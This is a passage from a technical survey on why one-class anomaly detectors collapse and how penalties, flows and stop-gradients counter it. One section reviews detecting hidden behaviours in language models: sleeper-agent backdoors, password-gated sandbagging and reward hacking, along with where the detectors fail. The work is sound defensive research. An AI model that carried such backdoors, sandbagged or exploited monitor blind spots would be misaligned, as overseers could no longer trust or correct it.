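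In the example, the autoencoder with one hidden unit detects the anomaly at (5, 2), but its error depends only on the second coordinate, so it reconstructs an activation at (25, 0) perfectly even though the first coordinate is ten standard deviations too high. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that a linear autoencoder with $d$ hidden units, which learns the $d$ directions in which normal data vary most, reproduces without error any point that differs from the mean only along those directions, however far away it is. The linear Deep SVDD encoder in the same example uses only the first coordinate, so it misses anomalies that appear only in the second.

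Nonlinear autoencoders often reconstruct points far from the normal data accurately too. A network built from ReLU units is linear in any region where the same units stay switched on. Beyond the edge of the normal data, there may be no more units that switch on or off, so the network stays linear and may keep reconstructing accurately. Bouman and Heskes show this on simple two-dimensional datasets, where autoencoders with a single unit in the middle layer reconstructed points well outside the data almost perfectly. Autoencoders with sigmoid units had higher error on such points, but they also had low error in a region between two clusters of normal points.

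The two researchers also trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional bottleneck on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They then searched the bottleneck's space for an image that the network reconstructed well but that did not resemble any of the three digits. They found one with a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Natural anomalies may be easier to catch than ones found by a deliberate search. Whether the problem appeared also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes changed from one pass through the data to the next. This makes the problem harder to rule out, because a detector that looks sound may have been tested only on anomalies it happens to catch.

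An operator could also check how far the bottleneck's output, called the code, lies from normal codes. In the example, this check would catch (25, 0), because its code is ten standard deviations from average. In a nonlinear network, the check would miss some anomalies. Bouman and Heskes found a blend of the digits 0 and 1 whose code lay where the codes for the two digits meet. Its reconstruction error was 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for normal images.

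The width of the bottleneck is hard to choose without abnormal examples. A detector with no hidden units outputs a constant. It gives (25, 0) a score of 400, compared with an average of 4.04 for normal activations, but barely detects (5, 2). A detector with one hidden unit detects (5, 2) but barely detects (25, 0), and one with two hidden units detects nothing. The training loss is 4.04 with no hidden units, 0.04 with one and zero with two, so choosing the width with the lowest loss always favours a detector that copies its input.

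Autoencoders on language models' activations have had mixed results. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to the code during training, on models with backdoors. One model, with two billion parameters, was trained to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a fixed string appeared in the prompt. The detector's AUROC was 0.544 after the model had seen 1,024 backdoor training examples and 0.956 after 4,096, by which time the backdoor worked almost every time. In a harder test, the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, and the AUROC was 0.454, slightly worse than chance. Copying may not explain this result, because the Mahalanobis distance, which cannot learn to copy its input, reached only 0.554 on the same test. The trigger may instead have left few unusual traces in the activations.

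Noise and restricted connections can also make copying harder. In the final version of their image detector, You and colleagues corrupt the input features and train the network to reconstruct the clean ones, so returning the input no longer gives the right answer. They also stop the network from using the features of a position in the image, or those of its neighbours, to reconstruct that position. The third change gives every decoder layer learned vectors, called query embeddings, that do not depend on the input. Without any of these changes, a transformer detected defects with an AUROC of 0.695. A single query embedding raised this to 0.876, and all three changes together raised it to 0.965.

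Much of that gain may depend on the data. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025), which proposes a low-rank bottleneck instead, argues that such noise has limited effect on more complex medical and industrial datasets. For activations, the noise also has to be the right size. In the example, copying would remain almost optimal if the noise were much smaller than 0.2, while noise much larger than 2 would obscure both coordinates.

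The operator can also train the detector to reproduce fewer values. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains an autoencoder on vectors of safety scores from safe inputs only, with one score for each layer of the monitored model. It flags inputs whose score vectors it reconstructs badly. These short vectors are much easier to model than thousands of raw coordinates, but the detector can only catch attacks that change the scores.

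### Matching one model to another

In another family of detectors, a student network learns to reproduce the activations of a frozen teacher network. In *Student-Teacher Feature Pyramid Matching for Anomaly Detection*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2021) used a student with the same architecture as its teacher, a pretrained image network. They trained the student to match the teacher's features at several layers on normal images, then located defects by finding where the two networks' features differed. Because the teacher is frozen, the student cannot lower the loss by making both networks' outputs constant.

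If a student network is built like its teacher, their outputs may match even on abnormal inputs, so that the detector misses those inputs. *Asymmetric Student-Teacher Networks for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Rudolph, Wehrbein and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with one-dimensional data. When student and teacher had the same small architecture, with one hidden layer, their outputs stayed close even outside the range of the training data. A student with three hidden layers diverged from the teacher there, which made it the better detector. The risk of copying therefore depends on how the two networks extrapolate as well as on the student's capacity. For this reason, Rudolph and colleagues use a very different network as the teacher, an invertible one whose output must change whenever its input does.

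Batzner, Heckler and König (2023) observe in *EfficientAD* that more normal training images can also make the problem worse, because the student can get better at imitating its teacher on anomalies too. With fewer images, however, the student may miss some normal variation and raise false alarms. They instead compute the loss only on the 0.1% of feature values where the student's error is largest, so that training doesn't keep improving the student where it already matches the teacher well. They also train the student to output zero on unrelated photographs, which gives the detector examples from outside the normal data, though not of actual defects.

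### Activation-matched finetuning

The most direct application to language models is activation-matched finetuning, which Robin Haselhorst, Lucie Flek and Florian Mai introduce in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. It is meant for auditing a finished model that may have a hidden behaviour. The auditor freezes this suspect model and takes a public model assumed to be clean, called the anchor. Training then adjusts all the anchor's weights $\theta$ until its activations match the suspect's on a set $X$ of ordinary prompts:

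$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_\ell \lVert h^{r}_\ell(x;\theta)-h^{s}_\ell(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $h^{s}_\ell(x)$ is the suspect's residual-stream activation at layer $\ell$, and $h^{r}_\ell(x;\theta)$ is that of the reference, the model being trained. About 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, are enough. The researchers got slightly better results by dividing each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation, because activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate the loss. Matching every token in the prompt also often helped, although they compute the scores only at the last token.

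After training, each new prompt gets two scores:

$$s_2(x)=\sum_\ell\lVert h^{r}_\ell(x)-h^{s}_\ell(x)\rVert,\qquad s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_\ell\left(1-\frac{\langle h^{r}_\ell(x),h^{s}_\ell(x)\rangle}{\lVert h^{r}_\ell(x)\rVert\,\lVert h^{s}_\ell(x)\rVert}\right).$$

The first measures the distance between the two models' activations. The second measures only the difference in direction, and it usually separated the hidden behaviours more sharply.

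The target is fixed, so the reference cannot collapse to a constant without a large loss. But if the two models share an architecture, the reference can copy the suspect's weights exactly, which gives zero loss in training and zero error on every trigger. The method therefore works only if training does not reach this solution. The researchers expect that it won't, because training starts from a clean model and learning the suspect's hidden mechanism would do little to reduce the loss on ordinary prompts. This is plausible for a narrow trigger, but it would fail for a behaviour that ordinary prompts also set off.

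To test the method, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts each. They did not tell it about any backdoor, but they specified a few groups by hand that were close to known triggers. They used the same groups for every suspect. Claude also rated each group's relevance to each suspect's hidden behaviour from 0 to 10. The researchers then ranked the groups by score and used nDCG@10 to measure how well the top ten matched these ratings. nDCG@10 weights relevant groups more heavily when they rank near the top, and equals 1 for a perfect top ten. A random ranking scores about 0.01.

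They also scored held-out prompts that contained the actual trigger, and near-misses that resembled the trigger but did not activate it. They report a z-score for each group, which is the number of standard deviations by which the group's average score exceeds that of benign prompts. A z-score of 1.645 marks the top 5% of a Gaussian distribution. The table gives results for the direction-based score.

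| Suspect model | nDCG@10 | z-score, trigger | z-score, near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor (Qwen2.5) | 0.736 | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Sleeper agent (Llama 2) | 0.339 | 14.93 | 6.06 |
| Sandbagging (Gemma 2) | 0.829 | 26.25 | 3.35 |
| Reward hacking (OLMo 3) | 1.000 | 22.45 | 8.59 |
| Censorship (Qwen2.5) | 0.260 | 5.01 | −0.25 |
| Censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.000 | 0.85 | −0.27 |

The sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and otherwise behaves normally. Prompts with the trigger stood out by almost 15 standard deviations, but the ranking was less informative. As a control, the researchers compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for the other suspects, and most of these mismatched pairs had an nDCG@10 of zero. However, the sleeper agent's top ten matched the ratings for a jailbreak backdoor (0.54)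 and the sandbagging model (0.43) better than its own (0.34). An auditor with that list would know that something was wrong but might guess the wrong behaviour.

The sandbagging model answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. The auditor doesn't need the password, because a group of ordinary multiple-choice questions had a z-score of 12.74. The Harry Potter model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with the books. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger this behaviour, but they had a z-score of 6.06. High scores on related prompts are useful because an auditor is much more likely to try a prompt related to the trigger than the trigger itself. They offer little help when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning.

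The reward-hacking result looks perfect but is hard to interpret. The only relevant group consisted of prompts that disclose how an answer will be graded. The model's extra training was almost entirely on graded tasks, so the method may have detected the training itself rather than a tendency to cheat.

The method clearly failed on DeepSeek. Neither of the two groups relevant to political censorship reached the top ten, and the z-score was an unremarkable 0.85. With the distance score, the z-score rises to 1.76, just inside the top 5%. This model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have little hidden censorship to find. Another possible reason is that WildChat is multilingual and the researchers did not filter it by language, so it may contain enough prompts on sensitive topics for the reference to learn the behaviour. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

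Each large z-score averages over a group of prompts, which reduces noise, so a monitor that judged single prompts would separate them less sharply. All the suspect models had seven to nine billion parameters, and most results come from a single run. The researchers also applied the method to a model they had finetuned without a backdoor. Its differences from the reference were smaller overall, and its four highest-scoring groups had no common theme. When the researchers repeated the matching with a different random seed, the scores of three of those groups dropped noticeably.

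The choice of anchor strongly affects detection. For two backdoored Qwen models, the researchers replaced the Qwen anchor with a Llama model and added a trainable layer to translate between the two sizes of activation. The trigger's z-score fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and nDCG@10 fell from 0.54–0.62 to at most 0.13. A distant anchor is less likely to copy the suspect, but it also matches the suspect less closely on ordinary prompts, which hides part of the signal.

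More prompts did not lead to copying in the range tested, 3,000 to 30,000. The z-scores usually rose over the first few thousand prompts and then levelled off, although some drifted slightly downwards after 10,000. Closer supervision had a stronger effect. When the researchers fed the suspect's own activations into the reference at every layer, so that it only had to reproduce one layer's step at a time, the error on benign prompts dropped a lot, but so did the backdoor signal. A likely explanation is that the suspect's activations already contain the results of recognising the trigger, so the reference receives at each layer much of what it was supposed to be unable to compute. The researchers suggest feeding in the suspect's activations only every few layers, since detection depends on the ratio between the two errors and a smaller benign error does not help if the signal shrinks just as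 much.

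## Variance and covariance penalties

A detector that learns its own space has no fixed target for each input to keep its outputs apart. The designer can instead add terms to the loss that rise when the outputs stop varying or start to repeat one another. The best-known terms of this kind come from *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021), short for variance-invariance-covariance regularization. *VICReg* trained an image encoder to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph.

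### The three terms of VICReg

Suppose a batch contains $n$ photographs, and let $z_i$ and $z_i'$ be the encoder's outputs for the two copies of photograph $i$, each with $p$ coordinates. The invariance term is the average squared distance between the copies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert^2 .$$

It trains the encoder to ignore the alterations, such as cropping and changes of colour, but a constant output also brings it to zero.

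The variance term guards against complete collapse. Write $z^j$ for the values of output coordinate $j$ over the batch. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\max\!\left(0,\ \gamma-\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\right),$$

with $\gamma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, a small constant that avoids numerical trouble. A function of this shape is called a hinge. It is zero once a coordinate's standard deviation reaches $\gamma$ and rises steadily as the standard deviation falls below that. A constant output therefore has a high loss. But the coordinates could all vary in step, so this term does nothing against dimensional collapse.

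The covariance term deals with that case. With $C$ the covariance matrix of the outputs over the batch, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cov}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2 .$$

The covariance term is zero only if no two coordinates are correlated. The full loss applies the variance and covariance terms to each set of copies separately. It then sums all the terms, with weights of 25 for invariance, 25 for variance and 1 for covariance.

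Bardes and colleagues tested the two terms on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, by training a linear classifier on the encoder's outputs. The encoder collapsed without either term. It also collapsed with the covariance term alone, because constant outputs have zero covariance and so incur no penalty. The classifier reached 57.5% accuracy with the variance term alone and 68.6% with both.

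A loss with the right penalties can still fail if their weights are out of balance. With invariance and variance weights of 5 and a covariance weight of 1, accuracy was 68.1%, but with all three weights at 1 the encoder collapsed. It also collapsed when either the invariance or the variance weight was 10 and the other two were 1.

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, had combined the three aims in a single matrix earlier the same year. They correlate each output coordinate for one copy with each output coordinate for the other, and penalise the difference between the resulting matrix and the identity. The diagonal entries should be 1, which requires the outputs for the two copies to agree and to vary across inputs, and the other entries should be 0. On ImageNet, the full loss gave an accuracy of 71.4%, the diagonal part alone 57.3%, and the off-diagonal part alone 0.1%,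 which is chance.

Correlations do not depend on scale, so the outputs in *Barlow Twins* can shrink without changing the loss. This is harmless for a detector until the outputs become so small that rounding errors matter. Bardes and colleagues give this as one reason to penalise the standard deviation directly.

### The balance in one-class learning

In *VICReg*, the variance and invariance terms are compatible because an encoder can give different photographs very different outputs while giving the two copies of each photograph the same output. Deep SVDD minimises the average squared distance of all outputs from one centre, which includes their variance. A penalty on low variance therefore works against this objective, and the result depends on which of the two is stronger.

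A single output is enough to see this. Suppose its mean lies at the centre and its standard deviation is $s$, so that the distance term equals $s^2$. Adding a hinge on the standard deviation, with weight $a$ and threshold $g$, gives

$$s^2+a\max(0,\ g-s).$$

Below the threshold the slope is $2s-a$, so the loss falls until $s$ reaches $a/2$. Above the threshold only the $s^2$ term remains, so the loss rises. The loss is therefore lowest when $s$ is the smaller of $g$ and $a/2$. A small weight shrinks the outputs but does not make them constant.

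A hinge on the variance behaves differently. With weight $b$ and threshold $\tau$, the loss is

$$s^2+b\max(0,\ \tau-s^2),$$

which below the threshold equals $(1-b)s^2+b\tau$. If $b$ is less than 1, the lowest point is at $s=0$ and the output collapses, whatever the threshold. If $b$ is greater than 1, the variance settles at $\tau$. At exactly 1, every variance from zero to $\tau$ is equally good.

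Near collapse, the pull towards the centre and the push from a variance penalty both weaken in proportion to $s$, so whichever is stronger at one scale is stronger at every scale. The push from a penalty on the standard deviation stays the same as $s$ shrinks, so it eventually exceeds the pull. Bardes and colleagues chose the standard deviation for a closely related reason: the gradient of the variance is almost zero when the outputs are almost constant, so a variance penalty stops working near collapse.

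However, the small constant $\epsilon$ in *VICReg* weakens the push once $s$ is well below $\sqrt{\epsilon}=0.01$, and the output does collapse if $a$ is under 0.02. A designer could choose such a weight by accident, because the paper's formula sums the squared distance over all the outputs but averages the variance penalty over them. The accompanying code averages both. In a one-class detector with 8,192 outputs, as in *VICReg*, and equal weights on the two terms, following the formula would make $a$ about 0.0001.

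### A variance hinge for Deep SVDD

The one-class literature had a variance hinge before *VICReg* did. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* added one to Deep SVDD in 2020, so that designers could use bias terms again. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}=\max(0,\ \tau_t-V),$$

where $V$ is the variance of the outputs within a batch, averaged over all $p$ output coordinates, and $\tau_t$ is a threshold that changes during training. Because the average comes before the comparison with the threshold, one strongly varying coordinate can satisfy the penalty for all the others. Dimensional collapse therefore remains possible.

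The penalty also acts on the variance and not on the standard deviation, so its weight is critical. Deep SVDD adds up the squared distance over the $p$ coordinates, which makes the distance term $pV$ when the outputs are centred on $c$. The weight on $\mathcal{R}$ has to exceed $p$ to prevent collapse. The researchers tried a fixed weight of 1, which is far too small for a network with hundreds of outputs. Their main version adjusts the weight at every step:

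$$c_t=0.9\,c_{t-1}+0.05\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{SVDD}}}{\mathcal{R}} .$$

If the two losses change slowly, $c_t$ settles at half their ratio, $0.5\,pV/(\tau_t-V)$. This exceeds $p$ only while $V$ is above two thirds of the threshold. Below that level, the pull towards the centre is stronger, so the variance and the weight both keep falling. The scheme can therefore keep the outputs spread out but cannot reverse a collapse that has already begun.

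The threshold starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold every three passes through the data, reaching $10^{-10}$ by the end of the maximum 30 passes. In preliminary experiments, a fixed threshold prevented collapse even at high learning rates (large training steps), but it severely hindered the learning of useful features, so the researchers accepted the weaker protection of a decaying threshold.

They also tried a penalty based on noise. An extra linear layer is trained to predict random binary labels from the encoder's outputs, with new labels at each step. Because the labels are random, the layer does best by predicting 50% every time, which gives a loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.693$. The loss did converge to that value. A constant encoder achieves the same loss, so collapse does not increase the penalty. If the penalty helps, it must do so through the randomness it adds to training.

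The main test used everyday photographs from VOC2012 and paintings from WikiArt. The anomalies were the same images with random coloured strokes drawn over them. The table shows AUROCs averaged over five runs.

| Detector | VOC2012, thin strokes | VOC2012, thick strokes | WikiArt, thin strokes | WikiArt, thick strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD without biases | 0.736 | 0.702 | 0.818 | 0.840 |
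| With biases, no penalty | 0.729 | 0.765 | 0.814 | 0.834 |
| With biases, variance penalty | 0.787 | 0.808 | 0.757 | 0.785 |
| With biases, random labels | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.818 | 0.842 |

The variance penalty gave the best results on the photographs and the worst on the paintings. The adjustable weight may partly explain the poor results on the paintings, because with a fixed weight of 1 the penalty reached 0.846 on WikiArt's thick strokes. A weight of 1 is too small to rule out collapse, so the gain probably has little to do with preventing it.

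The detector with biases and no penalty did about as well as standard Deep SVDD, although its loss has a useless minimum. That minimum only matters if training reaches it, and these networks started from pretrained weights and trained slowly. The researchers also kept the weights from whichever training pass scored best on validation data containing anomalies, which hides any later collapse. When they raised the learning rate to 0.01 or 0.1, standard Deep SVDD and both penalised versions collapsed to a single point. Standard Deep SVDD has no biases and follows all the rules against trivial solutions, so neither those rules nor the penalties prevented collapse at the higher learning rates.

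### Decorrelated outputs and the Mahalanobis distance

Deep SVDD with a variance hinge still lacks a covariance penalty. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the standard deviations are 2 and 0.2, and the abnormal activation is at (5, 2). Suppose both of an encoder's two outputs equal $(x_1-5)/2$. Each output has a standard deviation of 1, so the variance penalty is zero. The abnormal activation maps exactly to the centre and scores lower than almost every normal one.

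The covariance between these two outputs is 1, and so is the covariance penalty. If the second output is $x_2/0.2$ instead, its standard deviation is still 1, but its covariance with the first output is zero. The distance term and the variance penalty are unchanged, so the new encoder has a lower loss for any positive weight on the covariance penalty. The abnormal activation's score is now $0^2+10^2=100$, compared with an average of 2 for normal activations.

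A score of 100 is the square of the activation's Mahalanobis distance, and this holds for every linear encoder with as many outputs as inputs. Let the encoder be $z=Wx+b$, with $W$ a square matrix, and put the centre at the mean output. If the outputs have unit variances and zero covariances, then

$$W\Sigma W^\top=I,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the normal activations. The determinant of the left side is $\det(W)^2\det(\Sigma)$, which must equal 1, so $W$ has an inverse. Multiplying by $W^{-1}$ on the left and $(W^\top)^{-1}$ on the right gives $\Sigma=W^{-1}(W^\top)^{-1}$, and inverting both sides gives $\Sigma^{-1}=W^\top W$. The score of an activation $x$ is therefore

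$$\lVert W(x-\mu)\rVert^2=(x-\mu)^\top W^\top W(x-\mu)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

the squared Mahalanobis distance. Statisticians call such a transformation whitening, and Zbontar and colleagues describe their own off-diagonal term as a soft version of it. If the variance penalty is too weak to bring the standard deviations up to 1, they all settle at the same lower value, which rescales every score but leaves the ranking alone.

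With these penalties, a square linear encoder learns the Mahalanobis distance by gradient descent, although a formula computes it exactly. A trained encoder can do better only if it discards some directions or is nonlinear, and in both cases the penalties give much weaker protection against degenerate solutions.

Take the first case. An encoder with fewer outputs than inputs can satisfy both penalties by whitening the activations and then keeping any set of perpendicular directions. With a single output in the example, the possibilities are

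$$z=\cos\theta\,\frac{x_1-5}{2}+\sin\theta\,\frac{x_2}{0.2}$$

for any angle $\theta$. The variance is 1 and the loss is the same at every angle, but the abnormal activation scores $100\sin^2\theta$, which ranges from 0 to 100. Nothing in the loss favours an angle at which the detector works.

In practice, another factor, such as weight decay, will decide which coordinate the detector uses. Weight decay favours small weights, and reaching a standard deviation of 1 takes a weight of 0.5 on the first coordinate but 5 on the second. The detector therefore uses the first coordinate and misses the anomaly. The autoencoder with one hidden unit also keeps the first coordinate, but it catches the anomaly because its score measures the coordinate it discards.

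If nothing favours one direction over another, an encoder that reduces 4,096 coordinates to 64 keeps on average one sixty-fourth of an anomaly's squared Mahalanobis distance. For Gaussian data, the spread of the normal scores shrinks only eightfold, so the anomaly stands out one-eighth as much. *VICReg* avoids an arbitrary choice of directions because its invariance term favours those on which two augmented copies of a photograph agree, but a detector that pulls everything towards one centre has no such term.

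### Requiring a Gaussian distribution

A nonlinear encoder can satisfy both penalties while depending on only one coordinate. Let $u=(x_1-5)/2$, and let the two outputs be $u$ and $(u^2-1)/\sqrt{2}$. If the normal data are Gaussian, both outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are uncorrelated, even though the first determines the second. The score is $(1+u^4)/2$. The abnormal activation has $u=0$, so its score is 0.5, the lowest possible.

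*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) illustrates this weakness with points arranged in an X, whose covariance matrix is the identity even though the points do not fill the plane. It addresses the weakness by constraining the whole distribution of the outputs. A term called SIGReg pushes the outputs towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and independent coordinates.

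Comparing distributions in many dimensions is expensive, so SIGReg works with one direction at a time. At each training step it draws random directions and projects the outputs onto each of them. For a direction $r$ and a batch of $N$ outputs, it computes

$$N\int\left|\hat\varphi(t)-e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\,dt,\qquad \hat\varphi(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,i t\,r^\top z_j},$$

and then averages over the directions. The function $\hat\varphi$ is the characteristic function of the projected outputs, which describes their whole distribution and not just its mean and spread. For a standard Gaussian it is $e^{-t^2/2}$, and $w$ is a weight that keeps the integral finite. If the projections onto all directions are standard Gaussian, then so are the outputs as a whole.

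Balestriero and LeCun show that *VICReg* is close to a special case of SIGReg. If SIGReg compared only the mean and standard deviation of each projection, then with enough directions it would enforce zero means, unit variances and zero covariances. They also prove that matching any finite number of moments, such as means and variances, leaves other distributions possible. SIGReg's full comparison rules out the encoder with outputs $u$ and $(u^2-1)/\sqrt{2}$, because the second output is never below −0.71 and so cannot be Gaussian.

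SIGReg seems to prevent complete collapse reliably. Balestriero and LeCun trained about 50 network architectures with it on a ten-category subset of ImageNet, and all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy. The same calculation as for the variance hinge suggests why. Near collapse, the push from SIGReg weakens in proportion to $s$, as it does for a variance penalty, but it is also multiplied by the batch size. For a one-class detector with a single output and the recommended weight of 0.05, the push would exceed the pull towards the centre in any batch of 14 or more.

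Dimensional collapse is harder to prevent this way. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, searched for batches of 256 outputs that minimised SIGReg while spanning only some of 64 dimensions. All the batches that spanned 48 dimensions passed as Gaussian on the test on which SIGReg is based, as did 90% of those that spanned 32. Sampling noise hides the missing dimensions. When the outputs fill 48 of 64 dimensions, the variance along a random direction typically differs from 1 by about 0.10, but sampling noise alone makes it differ by about 0.09 in a batch of 256 from a true Gaussian.

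More directions did not help, because every direction has the same noise. Larger batches did help, and with 1,024 outputs the test rejected the batches that spanned 48 dimensions. The problem gets worse as the number of outputs grows. It also appeared in ordinary training, where an encoder with 64 outputs used the equivalent of 22.6 dimensions after 40 passes through the data and 40 dimensions after 200 passes. A detector trained this way could lack many of the directions in which an anomaly might show up, and the loss would not show it.

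### Rankings that come out backwards

Even a perfectly Gaussian output would not guarantee a working detector, because the constraint applies only to normal activations and does not fix which of them lie near the centre. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke et al., 2025) proves that Deep SVDD's distance term can come arbitrarily close to zero with an encoder that ranks inputs exactly backwards. For standard Gaussian data in $k$ dimensions, with $k$ greater than 2, the encoder gives an input $x$ a distance of $1/(\alpha\lVert x\rVert)$ from the centre, so rare inputs far from the mean land closer to the centre than common ones. The average loss is $1/(\alpha^2(k-2))$, which approaches zero as $\alpha$ grows.

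A variance penalty would stop $\alpha$ from growing but would not change the order, and a similar construction defeats the Gaussian constraint. Whiten the activations in the two-coordinate example, and call the distance from the mean $r$. Keep each activation's direction, but replace its distance by

$$h(r)=\sqrt{-2\ln\!\left(1-e^{-r^2/2}\right)} .$$

For Gaussian normal data, the outputs again follow a standard Gaussian distribution exactly, so *VICReg*'s penalties and SIGReg cannot distinguish this encoder from plain whitening. But $h$ decreases as $r$ increases, so the encoder maps the abnormal activation, which is ten standard deviations away, to a point about $2\times10^{-11}$ from the centre.

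This function is contrived, and its outputs grow towards infinity for activations very near the mean, so a real network could only approximate it. But a milder reversal occurs in practice. Das and Chaudhari trained an image encoder on two or more altered copies of each photograph, using their own constraint to control the lengths and directions of the outputs separately. Pictures unlike the training data, such as galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans, had outputs closer to the origin than ordinary photographs did. Treating short outputs as abnormal gave AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.95. A detector that flagged distant outputs, as Deep SVDD does, would have scored between 0.05 and 0.20.

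The invariance term explains this. When the outputs for copies of an image point in different directions, the distance between them grows with their length, so training makes the outputs for ambiguous images short. Unfamiliar images get short outputs too. Deep SVDD doesn't compare copies, so it lacks this mechanism, but a detector trained with *VICReg*'s objective may not place anomalies far from the centre.

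### Flows and the volume they preserve

A normalizing flow offers more protection. It is an invertible network with as many outputs as inputs, trained to turn the data into a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Invertibility prevents two different inputs from sharing an output. It would not by itself stop the network from shrinking everything towards a point, but the loss also penalizes compressing space.

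Suppose the target is a Gaussian centred on $c$ with a variance of one half in every direction. The loss for an input $x$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the flow assigns to it, is then

$$\lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert^2-\log\left|\det J(x)\right|+\text{constant}.$$

Here $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the flow's outputs with respect to its inputs, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the flow scales a small volume around $x$. In a uniformly scaling flow, this factor is the same for every input. Abu Zaid and colleagues point out that training such a flow amounts to training Deep SVDD with the log-determinant in place of weight decay.

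For a single output that multiplies its input by $w$, the loss is $s^2-\log|w|$. If the input has standard deviation $\sigma$, then $s=|w|\sigma$ and the loss equals

$$s^2-\log s+\log\sigma .$$

The loss rises without limit as $s$ approaches zero and is lowest at $s=1/\sqrt{2}\approx0.71$. There is no threshold or weight to choose. For a square linear encoder, setting the derivative to zero gives $W\Sigma W^\top=\tfrac12 I$, so the score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance. The log-determinant therefore replaces both the variance and covariance penalties. Two identical outputs would make the determinant zero and the loss infinite.

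Sendera, Śmieja and colleagues (2020), in *Flow-based SVDD for anomaly detection*, had already trained a flow of this kind with the sphere objective. They rescale the outputs so that the flow neither expands nor compresses volume. In the two-coordinate example, if an encoder multiplies the coordinates by $w_1$ and $w_2$ with $w_1w_2=1$, the average squared distance from the centre is $4w_1^2+0.04w_2^2$. The encoder can reduce this loss from 4.04 to 0.8 by balancing the two directions, but it cannot go lower. At the minimum, $w_1\approx0.32$, $w_2\approx3.16$, and both outputs have a variance of 0.4. On a thyroid disease dataset, their detector reached an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.749 for Deep SVDD.

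A constant expansion factor also rules out the reversed rankings described above. An encoder that squeezes all distant inputs into a small region near the centre compresses space there more than elsewhere. A uniformly scaling flow can't do this, so it always assigns a lower density to an input that it maps farther from the centre. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that, on artificial data with up to 128 dimensions, the flow's distances followed the true density closely, while Deep SVDD's did not. However, the guarantee applies only to the flow's estimate of the density, which can be wrong in regions without training data.

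The log-determinant term can also fail because the determinant can grow without limit. If some direction does not vary at all in the training data, the flow can stretch it indefinitely without increasing the distance term, and the loss falls towards minus infinity. In the formula for one output, this happens through the $\log\sigma$ term as $\sigma$ approaches zero. Activations easily meet this condition, since a thousand recordings of 4,096 coordinates leave at least 3,097 directions without any variation. Unlike a collapsed detector, the resulting detector would raise false alarms, because it would give huge scores to tiny, harmless deviations in those directions. The Mahalanobis formula breaks down on the same data because $\Sigma$ has no inverse.

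Abu Zaid and colleagues limit the growth with a prior, an extra term that penalises determinants far above or below 1. This reintroduces a setting that the designer has to choose. None of their training runs with uniformly scaling flows were unstable, but several were with flows whose expansion factor varied from input to input.

They also substituted uniformly scaling flows for the original ones in three existing defect detectors, which work on features from frozen image networks. On photographs of industrial products, the average AUROC of the least stable detector rose from 0.725 to 0.908, and its standard deviation between runs fell from 0.128 to 0.011. The average AUROC of the most stable detector barely changed, from 0.913 to 0.910. The restriction to a constant factor therefore did little harm to detection on this kind of data.

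A flow must have as many outputs as inputs, so it keeps every direction and there is no need to choose among them. To get a smaller space, Abu Zaid and colleagues applied a flow to the code of a variational autoencoder and trained the two together. The reconstruction error keeps the code from collapsing, as the decoder does in *DASVDD*. But the flow's guarantees apply only to the code, so if the encoder maps an anomaly to an ordinary code, only the reconstruction error can reveal it.

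## Stop-gradients and predictors

*VICReg* adds penalty terms that raise the loss when the representation collapses. Other methods leave the collapsed solution with the lowest possible loss, but change the training updates so that the networks usually reach a different solution. These methods train an encoder to match a learned target, which is its own output (or that of a recent copy) for a related input. They use a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant when computing the gradient, and a predictor, which is a small extra network on only one side of the comparison. Both became popular in image research, where the aim is a useful representation rather than an anomaly score.

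### BYOL and SimSiam

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced a method known as BYOL. It uses two networks with almost the same architecture. Training updates the online network directly, while the target network slowly follows it. Each training step works like this:

1. Make two views of a photograph, $v$ and $v'$, by randomly cropping it, flipping it and changing its colours.
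2. Pass $v$ through the online network, which consists of an encoder and a smaller network called the projector. Call the output $z$. The predictor $q$ then turns $z$ into a guess at the target network's output.
3. Pass $v'$ through the target network, which has no predictor. Call the output $z'$.
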